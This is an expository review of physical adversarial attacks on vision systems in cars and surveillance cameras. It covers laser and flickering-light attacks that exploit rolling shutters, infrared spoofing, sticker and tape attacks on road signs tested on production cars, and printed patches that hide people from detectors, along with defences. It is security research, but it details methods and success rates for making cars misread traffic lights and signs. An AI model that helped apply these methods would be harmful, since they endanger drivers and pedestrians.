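Two laboratory studies measured how much image classifiers depend on colour. Hosseini and Poovendran, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), shifted the hue and saturation of whole photographs but not the brightness, so people could still recognise the objects despite their unnatural colours. They tried random shifts on each picture until the network made a mistake. The classifier VGG16, which normally labels more than 90% of pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection correctly, got only 5.7% of the shifted ones right. This is a worst-case figure, because the search could pick a harmful shift for each picture, and a single accidental shift would do less damage.

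Colour casts can also arise by accident, when a camera's white balance misjudges the colour of the light. Afifi and Brown, in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019), imitated such errors and found that strong colour casts made networks worse at labelling images and at outlining the objects in them. The random colour changes that developers often add to training images did not imitate these errors well. Training on realistic white-balance errors helped, as did correcting the white balance before the network processed the image.

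Lengyel and colleagues point out in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) that a network that ignores colour is immune to colour shifts but loses useful information. Their networks apply what they learn about a shape in one hue to other hues, while keeping the colour information. This made them more robust when colours changed between training and testing. A car detector may lose little by ignoring colour in daylight, but a traffic-light recogniser needs it.

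### How a flashing lamp becomes a coloured band

A wrong white balance tints the whole picture, so an attacker who wants to change how one object appears needs to colour only part of the image. If the camera has a rolling shutter, the attacker can do this with a lamp that only switches on and off.

If each row starts a time t_row after the one above it and stays exposed for t_exp, the lamp affects row v only while it is on during that row's own exposure. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, express this for each colour channel as

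$$I(v) = I_{\text{amb}}(v) + I_{\text{lamp}}(v)\,g(v), \qquad g(v) = \frac{1}{t_{\text{exp}}}\int_{v\,t_{\text{row}}}^{v\,t_{\text{row}}+t_{\text{exp}}} f(t)\,dt$$

I_amb is the image in ordinary light, and I_lamp is what the lamp would add if it were always on. The lamp's brightness at time t is f(t), between 0 and 1, and g(v) is its average brightness during the exposure of row v. A flash of red light raises the red channel in only some rows, producing a red horizontal band in the image.

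Even an extremely short flash colours more than one row, because the exposures of neighbouring rows overlap. It colours t_exp / t_row rows, which is the exposure time divided by the delay between the starts of successive rows. The camera that Guo and colleagues used starts a new row every 30 microseconds, so a flash colours about 33 rows at an exposure of 1/1000 s and about 133 at 1/250 s. A road sign 75 cm tall and 20 m away fills about 150 rows of that camera's image, so the shorter exposure allows several distinct bands on the sign, while the longer one blurs them into a single tint.

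On a 1:10 scale model of a road, Guo and colleagues found that flickering light reliably produced the chosen wrong reading of a sign at exposures of 1/750 s or less. At 1/500 s it did so only at distances equivalent to less than 17.5 m, and at 1/250 s it never did. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), an earlier study of the same effect, also identified long exposures as an obstacle to the attack. Car cameras usually need short exposures in daylight to avoid motion blur, so they can't simply use longer ones as a defence.

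### Turning a red light green

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, directed a flashing laser into the camera to colour the part of the image that contained a traffic light. For each colour channel, they modelled the result as

$$X' = \min(X + I f_X,\; 255)$$

X is the original value from 0 to 255, I is the strength of the laser, and f_X is how strongly the sensor registers the laser's colour in that channel. The formula only adds light, so a green laser can't remove the red of a lit lamp. As an illustration, if a red lamp has red, green and blue values of 230, 40 and 30, a laser that adds 20, 190 and 40 changes them to 250, 230 and 70, which is yellow. The unlit lamps below it, at perhaps 20 in each channel, become 40, 210 and 60, a clear green. The attacker doesn't need to turn the red lamp fully green here, because the rest of the signal now looks green.

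For the attack to work, the system must also keep detecting the traffic light, since most systems first draw a box around it and then judge its colour. In the experiments, a band over the entire light barely changed the detector's confidence, but a band over only part of it lowered the confidence a great deal, probably because it broke up the light's outline. A much wider band also made the light harder to detect. A small band slightly taller than the traffic light is therefore enough, and works better than tinting the whole picture.

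Yan and colleagues first simulated the attack on street photographs that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, had read correctly. Under the simulated attack, it read 45 of 248 red lights as green (18%) and 86 of 250 green lights as red (34%). An attack counted as a success if any of 49 combinations of laser strength worked on that light. With the single combination that worked best across all lights, the rates were 14.5% for red lights and 26.8% for green.

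The next tests used a real laser, a real traffic light and five cameras, all stationary. The researchers sent the images to Apollo and to a recogniser developed for a competition by the company Nexar. The table gives the two systems' average result for each camera. "Missed" means the system no longer detected a traffic light at all.

| Camera | Red read as green | Red missed | Green read as red | Green missed |
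|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR0132AT, a sensor that Tesla is believed to use | 30% | 17% | 86% | 11% |
| Xiaomi dashboard camera | 24% | 49% | 41% | 31% |
| Hikvision dashboard camera | 8% | 27% | 30% | 59% |
| OPPO phone | 32% | 52% | 39% | 45% |
| OpenMV development camera | 9% | 57% | 74% | 26% |
| Average | 21% | 40% | 54% | 35% |

The paper's text gives 45% as the overall rate for green read as red, but its figures for the individual cameras average 54%. The differences between cameras are larger than this discrepancy. On average, a red light went undetected about twice as often as it was read as green, and an undetected light is less dangerous if the car has a map showing that there should be one.

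### Against a moving car

A moving car makes the attack harder because the traffic light changes position in the image and the attacker has to keep the beam on a small lens. Yan and colleagues tested these two problems separately. They first put the laser inside the car to remove the aiming problem, and drove at 5 to 20 km/h. Apollo misread the traffic light over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 runs. In the most successful attacks, the error lasted more than a second.

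A researcher then stood at the roadside, 40 to 80 m from the car, and aimed the laser by hand. The beam stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 runs, or 87.5% (the paper prints 89.8%). Apollo read red as green in 16 of 38 runs (42%) and green as red in 9 of 50 (18%). Unstable aiming explains why the overall rate was lower than with the laser in the car, but not why red-to-green became the easier direction. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a later study of attacks on traffic-light detectors, describes the green-to-red attack as the stronger one, which is true of the stationary tests but not of these runs.

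The roadside result is the most relevant to real traffic. It is far below the 86% in the paper's abstract, but still high for an attack that could send a car through a red light. However, the car was slow, the test took place in an enclosed field, and the team could study the camera beforehand. The attacker also can't tell from outside exactly when the camera starts each frame, so the band may appear above or below the traffic light, or drift across it and colour it for only a few seconds.

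The researchers replayed only their most successful recordings in a driving simulator to see what a car might do. The driving software, Apollo, began to brake or move off less than half a second after the reading changed. In some runs it drove through a red light and hit other traffic, or stopped in the middle of the junction. The software can therefore act on a brief false reading, but runs chosen this way don't show how often an attack would cause a crash.

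Yan and colleagues warn that the beam could also damage the eyes of passengers who look into it for long, so an attacker might injure the driver as well as mislead the camera.

### Flickering light on road signs

Guo and colleagues avoided having to aim light at the camera by lighting the sign instead. Their system, GhostStripe, uses coloured diodes that flicker so fast that passers-by see what looks like an ordinary lamp shining on the sign.

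*Invisible Perturbations* had already used flickering light to mislead a classifier, but without synchronisation the stripes land in a different place in each frame. On a real road, this made the wrong readings switch from one sign to another, which a car could detect as a fault. GhostStripe therefore tracks the approaching car and adjusts the flicker as the sign's size and position change in the camera's view. One version needs no access to the car, but the attacker can't choose which wrong sign the car will read. The other version allows that choice but needs a sensor on the car's camera cable, which somebody would have to install, for example during maintenance.

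The outdoor tests used a real stop sign, a car moving at about 10 km/h, and the camera that Baidu recommends for Apollo. The researchers supplied the detector and their own sign classifier, which made no errors when there was no attack. The attack that needed no access to the camera cable caused a misreading in an average of 81.5% of frames when the attackers knew the classifier's internals, and 73.4% when they could only query it. The most frequent wrong sign appeared in only about half of all frames. When the attackers had access to the cable, the classifier reported the sign they had chosen, "priority road", in about 83% of frames. The widely quoted figures of 94% and 97% come from the best single runs.

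The older flicker method also caused misreadings in 54.5% of frames, but its most frequent wrong sign appeared in only 22.4%. GhostStripe's advantage is therefore mostly that it produces the same wrong sign more consistently. Without tracking, the version with cable access produced the attacker's chosen sign in 35.3% of frames instead of 83%. Varying the speed between 10 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference.

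The attack's success varied considerably between signs. In a stationary test, it misled the classifier about a yield sign in 54.8% of frames when the attacker had inside knowledge of the classifier, and in none without it. The yield sign probably resisted the attack because coloured stripes don't alter its inverted triangle, a shape no other common sign shares. Stop signs also have a distinctive shape but were easily misread, so shape protects a sign only if the classifier gives it enough weight.

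Ambient light also limits the attack. Direct sunlight overpowers the lamp, and at night a camera usually lengthens its exposure, which blurs the stripes. The attack should therefore work best between these extremes, but the outdoor tests took place only during the day, under partly cloudy skies.

A third limit is that GhostStripe works on one car at a time, because it has to match that car's camera and follow the car. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they alter the scene, the incoming light or the camera itself, and notes that an altered scene affects any vehicle that passes. A sticker on a sign is an attack of this first kind. A reader of Schneier on Security suggested that removing the stop sign would be simpler and would also work on human drivers. Flicker makes more sense for an attacker who wants to mislead one particular car and leave the sign looking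 normal.

Guo and colleagues did not test whether a car would act on the false reading. They knew of no public driving software that used signs read from the camera while driving.

### Light that people cannot see

People can see the lamp used in GhostStripe, even though they can't see it flicker. Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, tried to hide the light source too. The eye averages light over a much longer time than a camera spends on one row. A laser that is strong for a tiny fraction of each frame can therefore saturate some rows while its average brightness stays too low for a person to notice.

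Stein and Stern pointed such a laser at a laptop camera filming a coffee mug. The pulses were not synchronised with the camera's frames, so the researchers optimised them by expectation over transformation, averaging over possible start times instead of viewing angles. ResNet50, a standard classifier, mislabelled the mug in 85% of 254 trials. Longer pulses raised this to 98% but made the laser easier to see.

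By their calculation, the source was visible only within about 5 degrees of the camera's axis at the weaker setting and about 15 degrees at the stronger one. A driver sits close to the camera and looks in the same direction, so may be one of the few people able to notice the light. The experiment is also limited evidence about roads, because it used one object and one classifier in a dark room. In daylight the camera would probably choose a shorter exposure, so each pulse would reach fewer rows.

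People see hardly any light beyond a wavelength of about 700 nanometres, but silicon sensors respond well past that limit, so cameras can detect infrared light that people can't see. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that infrared lamps appeared magenta in camera images (*I Can See the Light*, 2021). They attribute this to infrared being close to red, but that alone would make the lamps look red. The colour filters on a sensor also let infrared through to the blue and green pixels. White balance then usually amplifies red and blue more than green, which turns a nearly colourless signal magenta.

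Wang and colleagues used infrared light to show a Tesla Model 3 a red traffic light that did not exist. They also asked 100 men and 100 women whether they could see infrared light. Seven could see some of the wavelengths above 780 nanometres, and none could see those above 900. Unlike a banded image, the false light requires no flicker or rolling shutter, but it works only on cameras that admit infrared. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), which describes a similar attack with infrared light reflected from road signs, notes that commercial cameras typically have infrared filters, but that some driverless vehicles omit them to detect more in the dark.

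### Which defences would work

With a global shutter, a flash can no longer colour a narrow band of the image, but it can still tint the entire frame. According to Yan and colleagues' tests with wide bands, this often makes the detector miss the traffic light instead of misreading its colour. Switching to a global shutter therefore turns much of the spoofing into denial, which a car can handle more safely. The main objection is cost, because most car cameras use rolling-shutter sensors, which are cheaper.

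Some light attacks remain possible even then. *Fool the Stoplight* describes one that points a laser at the traffic light instead of the camera. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) examines cameras that merge several exposures into one image to cover a wider range of brightness. A pulse of light can fall into one exposure and miss the next, so the merged image can be inconsistent even when the camera exposes all rows together.

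Yan and colleagues proposed two seemingly cheaper changes that keep the rolling shutter. The sensor could expose its rows in a random order, which scatters the coloured band over the whole image. Alternatively, it could start each frame at a random row, so that the band moves between frames and rarely covers the traffic light in consecutive ones. They simulated only the random order.

Random row order would make the vertical edges of objects moving sideways look ragged. A sensor with 1,088 rows and 30 microseconds between them takes 33 milliseconds to go through the image, and an object moving sideways at 300 pixels per second shifts by about 10 pixels in that time. With the usual order, this only makes the object's vertical edges lean slightly, but with a random order neighbouring rows would be offset by up to 10 pixels. The random start avoids most of this because it leaves only one break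 in the picture.

Infrared filters are the most direct defence against invisible infrared lamps, but they do nothing against visible lasers or diodes. They also reduce night vision, which is a better objection to them than expense. Wang and colleagues argued that fitting them to several cameras on each of more than 500,000 cars a year would be too expensive, but this is not very convincing because ordinary cameras already include them.

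They proposed software instead, because they had observed that objects absorb infrared more than visible light. A camera should therefore record a visible lamp's reflections on its surroundings but none from an infrared lamp, so a bright magenta spot without reflections would be suspicious. The method worked in their experiments. But the attack in *Invisible Reflections* depends on a camera recording infrared light reflected from a sign, so infrared reflections can't always be missing from the image.

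A second camera may help against flicker, because a pattern made for one camera usually fails on another with a different lens, exposure or position. The benefit depends on how the car uses the two cameras. Guo and colleagues note that Apollo reads traffic lights with its telephoto camera first and keeps the wide-angle camera as a backup, so an attacker can concentrate on the telephoto camera. They also suggest training the classifier on striped images, though this may make it worse at reading normal signs.

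Maps help with some of these errors much more than with others. Apollo uses a detailed map to decide where in the image to look for a traffic light. Such a map would rule out the moon on an open road, or an infrared signal where there is no junction, and would alert the car to a light that its camera had missed. But a map doesn't show a light's current colour, so it offers no protection when a laser recolours a real traffic light.

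A map can do more for road signs, because a stop sign always means the same thing and the map can store that meaning. The car could then follow the map when the camera's reading differs. Guo and colleagues object that detailed maps are expensive to make and update, may not cover rural areas, and can miss temporary signs at roadworks.

The car also has to locate itself on the map. *Fool the Stoplight* lists false satellite-positioning signals among the known attacks on traffic-light recognition, and Yan and colleagues cite one that makes the car look for the light in the wrong part of the image. Wang and colleagues found that infrared lamps can also disturb camera-based positioning. The software tracks distinctive points from frame to frame to work out how the car has moved, and it may use the lamps as such points. If an attacker then moves the lamps or switches them off, the car can misjudge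 its position on the map, and therefore where the traffic light should be.

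## Stickers on road signs, from the laboratory to commercial cars

A sticker on a road sign needs no power or timing, unlike GhostStripe's lamp, but its fixed pattern has to mislead cars with different cameras and software.

The best-known evidence that stickers on road signs can disrupt camera-based perception is a 2017 experiment on a stop sign. The experiment didn't test any car's own software, and researchers took several years to find out how well the result applies to commercial cars.

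### A stop sign read as a speed limit

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted a classifier to read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, using changes that people would take for graffiti. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, looks for a change δ to the sign's surface:

$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda \lVert M\delta \rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS}(M\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

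M is a mask, a grid with ones where a sticker may go and zeros elsewhere, so Mδ is the part of the change that the attacker prints. Each x_i is a picture of the sign, and T_i rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in that picture. The classifier's output is f, and J measures how far that output is from the label y* that the attacker wants. As in expectation over transformation, E averages over many views, and the term with λ keeps the change small.

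The mask limits the pattern to a few stickers instead of the whole sign. To choose its shape, the researchers first let the change cover the entire sign, with a penalty for altering many pixels. The pixels that still changed showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then computed the final pattern for those areas only.

For each colour in the pattern, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together the differences between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. The product is zero if the printer can match the colour exactly. The score is the sum of these products, so minimising it during optimisation discourages colours that would print incorrectly.

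Athalye and colleagues had simulated all the views of their turtle. Eykholt and colleagues added real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, because a simulation can miss physical effects.

The main target was LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in the image, and a final layer that produces the label. The researchers trained it themselves on LISA, a collection of pictures of 47 kinds of American road sign. They used only the 17 most common kinds because LISA has far more pictures of some signs than of others. The network labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly.

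The researchers photographed the altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 m away and up to 60 degrees to the side. With black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier chose "speed limit 45" every time. Some results were close, such as one photograph from 1.5 m in which the speed limit scored 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. A second set of stickers, which spelled "love" and "hate", succeeded in 10 of the 15 positions.

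In the moving test, a phone in a car filmed the stop sign as the car approached at up to 32 km/h. The classifier labelled the sign with black and white stickers as the speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames, but labelled an unaltered sign correctly in every sampled frame. The method also worked on a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, which labelled the stickered stop sign as a limit of 80 in 12 of 15 photographs and 87.5% of frames.

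These are white-box results, and the researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classification. With random crops that kept most of the sign, LISA-CNN output the speed limit label in about 70% of cases and a wrong label of any kind in 90%.

### The objection that cars use detectors

The hand-cropping was disputed because a car needs a detector that can find the sign in a full scene at many distances. In the same month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that patterns printed on signs would fail under those conditions. A pattern that works at one distance loses its fine detail at another, so a car would still read the sign correctly in most frames.

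Researchers printed stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 m, and ran the detector YOLO on the photographs. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 29% of the signs with one type of alteration, compared with 65% of unaltered signs. At 1.5 m, it detected 27% and 28% respectively, so the alteration had almost no effect.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. YOLO missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, so a pattern could cause few additional misses, and the researchers hadn't optimised any of their patterns for more than one view. They also found that a coarser pattern, computed against a classifier, worked better from farther away. It reduced recognition to 70% of the rate for unaltered signs at 0.5 m and to 23% at 1.5 m. Distance evidently weakens fine patterns but can make coarse ones more effective.

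Three months later, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker experiment. Both detected every altered sign in the still pictures. In the videos, they detected altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

Their explanation was that cropping and resizing had removed most of the variation that a moving camera produces. A sign cropped along its edges and scaled to the classifier's 32 × 32 pixels looks much the same from 5 m as from 20 m, apart from lost detail. A detector has to draw its own box, which is rarely exact, so the pattern is slightly shifted or at a different scale. Detectors can also use the sign's surroundings, which the cropping had removed.

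This was a fair criticism of the experiment, but the stickers were made for a classifier, so the test showed only that they did not transfer to two detectors. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. In December, three of the four fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN with physical objects, although the objects needed large, visible changes (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

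### Making the sign disappear

The creators of the stickers then adapted RP2 to detectors. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked YOLO v2, which divides the picture into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each. That makes 1,805 boxes, and the sign stays hidden only if none of them passes the detection threshold as a stop sign. The researchers therefore replaced J with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

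$$J_d = \max_{s,\,b} P(\text{stop sign} \mid \text{cell } s,\ \text{box } b)$$

Each time the optimisation lowers the highest score, another box may become the highest, so it gradually pushes all of them down.

Their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture. They solved this by placing the sign at random positions and angles during the optimisation. They also replaced the penalty on the size of the change with one on differences between neighbouring pixels. The new penalty produced smoother patterns that worked from further away, which is consistent with the coarse pattern in Lu and colleagues' first experiment.

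The researchers started filming 9 m from the signs and continued until the signs left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign, for a poster covering the whole sign and for two stickers. The researchers computed the patterns against YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the patterns transfer to a different detector.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
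|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The test closest to a real attack used stickers outdoors on a detector that the attacker couldn't inspect, and it had the lowest success rate, 18.9%. Even that may overstate the threat. Faster R-CNN kept only boxes that scored at least 0.8, which made the sign easier to hide than YOLO v2's threshold of 0.1 would have. The figures also include any frames in which the detector would have missed an unaltered sign.

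The distance is another limit. A car at 50 km/h covers 9 m in about 0.65 seconds, so it would have to detect the sign much earlier to stop for it. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that YOLO v2 still found the sign in some frames, but expected a real system to decide by the majority of frames. If so, a success rate of 63.5% could be enough to hide the sign.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN directly with white-box access. This detector proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. ShapeShifter averages the error over all the proposed regions, so that the detector gives each one the same wrong label. The step in which the detector discards overlapping regions gives the optimisation no direction for improvement, so the researchers let the detector choose its regions at each iteration, then treated them as fixed while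 they adjusted the pattern.

Chen and colleagues changed only the red area of their printed signs and kept the white lettering. Indoors, at distances of 1.5 to 12 m, Faster R-CNN labelled one of these signs "person" in 87% of photographs. They also report that their signs consistently misled the detector in videos from a moving car.

Together, these experiments answered Lu and colleagues' original question by showing that a physical pattern can fool a detector over a range of distances and angles if its maker optimises it for that range. They did not establish whether such a pattern would also fool the unknown software in a commercial car.

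### Tape on a speed-limit sign

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled it in real driving. The security company McAfee reported a better-known attack a year later.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how its researchers first designed stickers to mislead their own classifier, which used a webcam. They then tried the stickers on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars had Tesla's "hardware pack 1", with a Mobileye camera system based on the EyeQ3 chip. The system read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working, and found that it still worked with a single short piece of black tape on the "3".

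The product was therefore easier to mislead than the laboratory classifier, which took several stickers to fool. But the tape is hardly a computed pattern, because it just makes a 3 look more like an 8. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Mobileye responded that a person could have misread the sign too. That is possible at a glance, but McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign didn't notice any alteration.

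The misreading mattered because the cruise control could adopt the speed on the sign. In McAfee's demonstration, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* therefore overstates the result when it says that both cars "sped up 50 miles". The attack also seemed to cause acceleration only with the first version of the feature, and only after the driver had switched it on in a particular way.

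McAfee's researchers also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not misread the sign, but they describe this testing as very limited. The newest Teslas of the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and apparently did not read speed-limit signs at all. TechSpot reported that Tesla said it would not fix the older hardware.

Some attacks on commercial systems use projected signs instead of real ones. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) found that the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on driver-warning system, accepted speed-limit signs projected for a fraction of a second. When the projector was mounted on a drone, the system displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a road with a limit of 30 km/h.

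Fortune (2020) reported that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, saw McAfee's result as a sign of a weakness in the systems behind self-driving cars generally, not just in Tesla's or Mobileye's. A test of one camera generation can't establish how widespread the weakness is, which would require trying the same attacks on several makes of car.

### Published attacks on four production cars

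Wang, Xie and colleagues ran such a test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They used four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four they used or which result belongs to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five pairs of car and sign to test.

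Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that hide signs and whose creators had shown that they transfer between models in the physical world. They were SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019), FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022) and the version of RP2 for detectors. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. When they repeated the original white-box tests, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published rates, and their version of SIB did considerably better than the original. Poor copies therefore probably don't explain the failures on the cars.

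The researchers computed each of three attacks against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested the attacks on five pairs of car and sign, which made 30 combinations, and drove three runs for each at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign to the driver when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed limit sign. Without an attack, every car showed the sign every time.

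| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that hid the sign from a production car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

Both successful combinations used the stop sign and the car that recognised both kinds of sign, and both worked in all three runs. None of the 18 combinations with a speed-limit sign worked.

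The original success rates predicted these results poorly. RP2's 18.9%, the outdoor sticker result, was the lowest figure in the earlier table, yet RP2 hid a stop sign from a production car every time. FTE had by far the highest claimed rate and a reported success against a commercial car, but it worked on none of these four.

The 6.7% comes entirely from one model, which missed the stop sign every time with either of two patterns. The other models never missed a sign, so the figure is not the chance that any given car will miss an altered sign. These attacks would do little to disrupt traffic in general, but an attacker who knew which model was vulnerable could rely on them. The 6.7% is also only loosely comparable with the 51.6%, because the older studies mostly counted frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted complete drives past the sign.

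With only three runs per combination, an attack that worked half the time would still fail every run in one case out of eight. The researchers argue that the car has several chances to detect the sign in each run, so three identical outcomes are stronger evidence than they seem. They add that the light would have changed during longer outdoor tests. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't rule out attacks that work occasionally.

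Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This claim is too strong, because the figure includes all sales of the five brands, and other models from the same brand may have different cameras or software.

### Cars that remember a sign

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. They displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. The three cars still treated the sign as present in every trial and cleared it only after passing the spot. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, never did this. By comparison, an ordinary object tracker typically keeps an object for at most about three seconds after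 detection stops.

Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would go by the result from the majority of camera frames. If a car instead stores a sign after one clear view, an attacker has to keep the sign hidden during the entire approach.

Wang and colleagues express this in a formula. Suppose a detector normally recognises the sign from a distance d, the car travels at speed v, and it needs a time t to store a sign. The approach then contains d/(vt) stretches, each long enough for the car to store the sign. If researchers have measured the attack's success rate f_i in n equal distance ranges, the estimated chance of hiding the sign throughout is

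$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The exponent is the number of these stretches in each distance range. For an attack that makes a false sign appear, one success is enough, so the chance is one minus the probability of failing in every stretch:

$$\mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

An attack that hides a sign with a success rate of 80% in each of five stretches has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of hiding it throughout. An attack that makes a false sign appear with a success rate of only 20% in each stretch has a 67% chance of working at least once.

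One weak range can greatly reduce an attack's success against a car that remembers signs. In Wang and colleagues' white-box test, RP2 hid the stop sign in nearly all frames beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, with an average of 56.8% over all ranges. For a car at 30 mph that needs one second to store a sign, the formula gives RP2 a 15% chance of hiding it throughout. If the car needs only half a second, the chance is about 2%. Wang and colleagues averaged over three speeds and storage times of up to one second, and got 6.6%. By the same calculation, FTE fell from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%, so memory makes a strong white-box attack less successful but doesn't make it harmless.

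The exact numbers may be inaccurate because the formula multiplies the rates as if success in one stretch were independent of success in the next. The pattern, the weather and the camera stay the same across stretches, so successes probably occur together, and the true chance of hiding a sign may be higher. The results on the cars also suggest this, since each combination worked either in all three runs or in none.

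Memory of signs also can't explain all the failed attacks on the road. All six attacks on the stop sign failed against the car without memory, and the only car that missed a sign had one. In the two attacks that succeeded, the pattern must have kept the sign hidden during the whole approach. Many of the other attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly to unfamiliar software, whether or not the car remembers signs.

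The low speed of the test may have made the sign harder to hide than it would be in traffic. At 8 km/h, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph (48 km/h). In the car park rooftop test, a car that stores the signs it detects therefore had far more opportunities to store the sign than it would on a street.

Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that create false signs. SIB has one version that hides signs and one that creates them. In the white-box tests, the hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as the creating version. Once Wang and colleagues included memory, the creating version succeeded more often, at 87.6% against 45.1%. The gap was wider when they tested transfer to other models, at 64.2% against 12.4%. These figures come from public detectors, because the researchers tried only hiding attacks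 on the four cars. If the cars behave as the formula predicts, a false sign that the camera detects for a second could matter more than stickers that hide a real one for most of the approach.

The original stickers fit neither type because they were meant to make a stop sign look like a speed limit. Wang and colleagues did not test such misreadings on the cars. The effect of memory would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, a speed-limit attack has to work only in the last stretch before the sign; otherwise, the first reading, made from furthest away, decides the outcome. The same uncertainty applies to GhostStripe's flickering light, whose success rates are also measured per frame.

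## Printed patches and clothing that hide people

A stop sign is rigid and always has the same shape and colours, so an attacker can compute stickers for that exact object. People differ in build, clothes and posture, so a pattern that hides them has to work on bodies its maker has never seen. A pattern on the chest also has to work while the face, arms and legs remain visible.

### A cardboard square against YOLOv2

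Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, printed such a pattern on a board about 40 cm square. The board hid the person holding it from the detector YOLOv2. They imagined an intruder holding the board towards a surveillance camera.

They computed the pattern on photographs of pedestrians. YOLOv2 found the people in each photograph, and the software pasted the current pattern onto each of them with random changes in angle, size, brightness, contrast and noise. It then ran the detector again and adjusted the pattern to reduce

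$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

where α and β set how much the first two terms count. The first is a non-printability score, similar to the one Eykholt and colleagues used for their stop-sign stickers:

$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

For each pixel p of the pattern P, it measures the distance to the nearest colour in C, the set of colours a printer can produce. The second term keeps the pattern smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, as Eykholt and colleagues did in their attack on detectors:

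$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{p \in P} \sqrt{d_{\text{below}}(p)^2 + d_{\text{right}}(p)^2}$$

Here d_below and d_right are the differences between pixel p and its neighbours below and to the right. The term is large for patterns that look like random noise.

L_obj does the hiding. It is the highest objectness in the picture, which is the detector's estimate that a box contains an object of any kind. YOLOv2 separately estimates which class the object belongs to, and the confidence score for a class is the product of the two:

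$$\text{score}(\text{class}) = P(\text{object}) \times P(\text{class} \mid \text{object})$$

Suppose a box has an objectness of 0.9 and the detector gives "person" a probability of 0.95, for a score of 0.86. An attack that changes only the class probabilities might lower "person" to 0.3 and raise "teddy bear" to 0.6. With a detection threshold of 0.4, the detector keeps the box but labels it a teddy bear, with a score of 0.54. If the attack instead lowers the objectness to 0.1, no class can score more than 0.1, and the detector discards the box.

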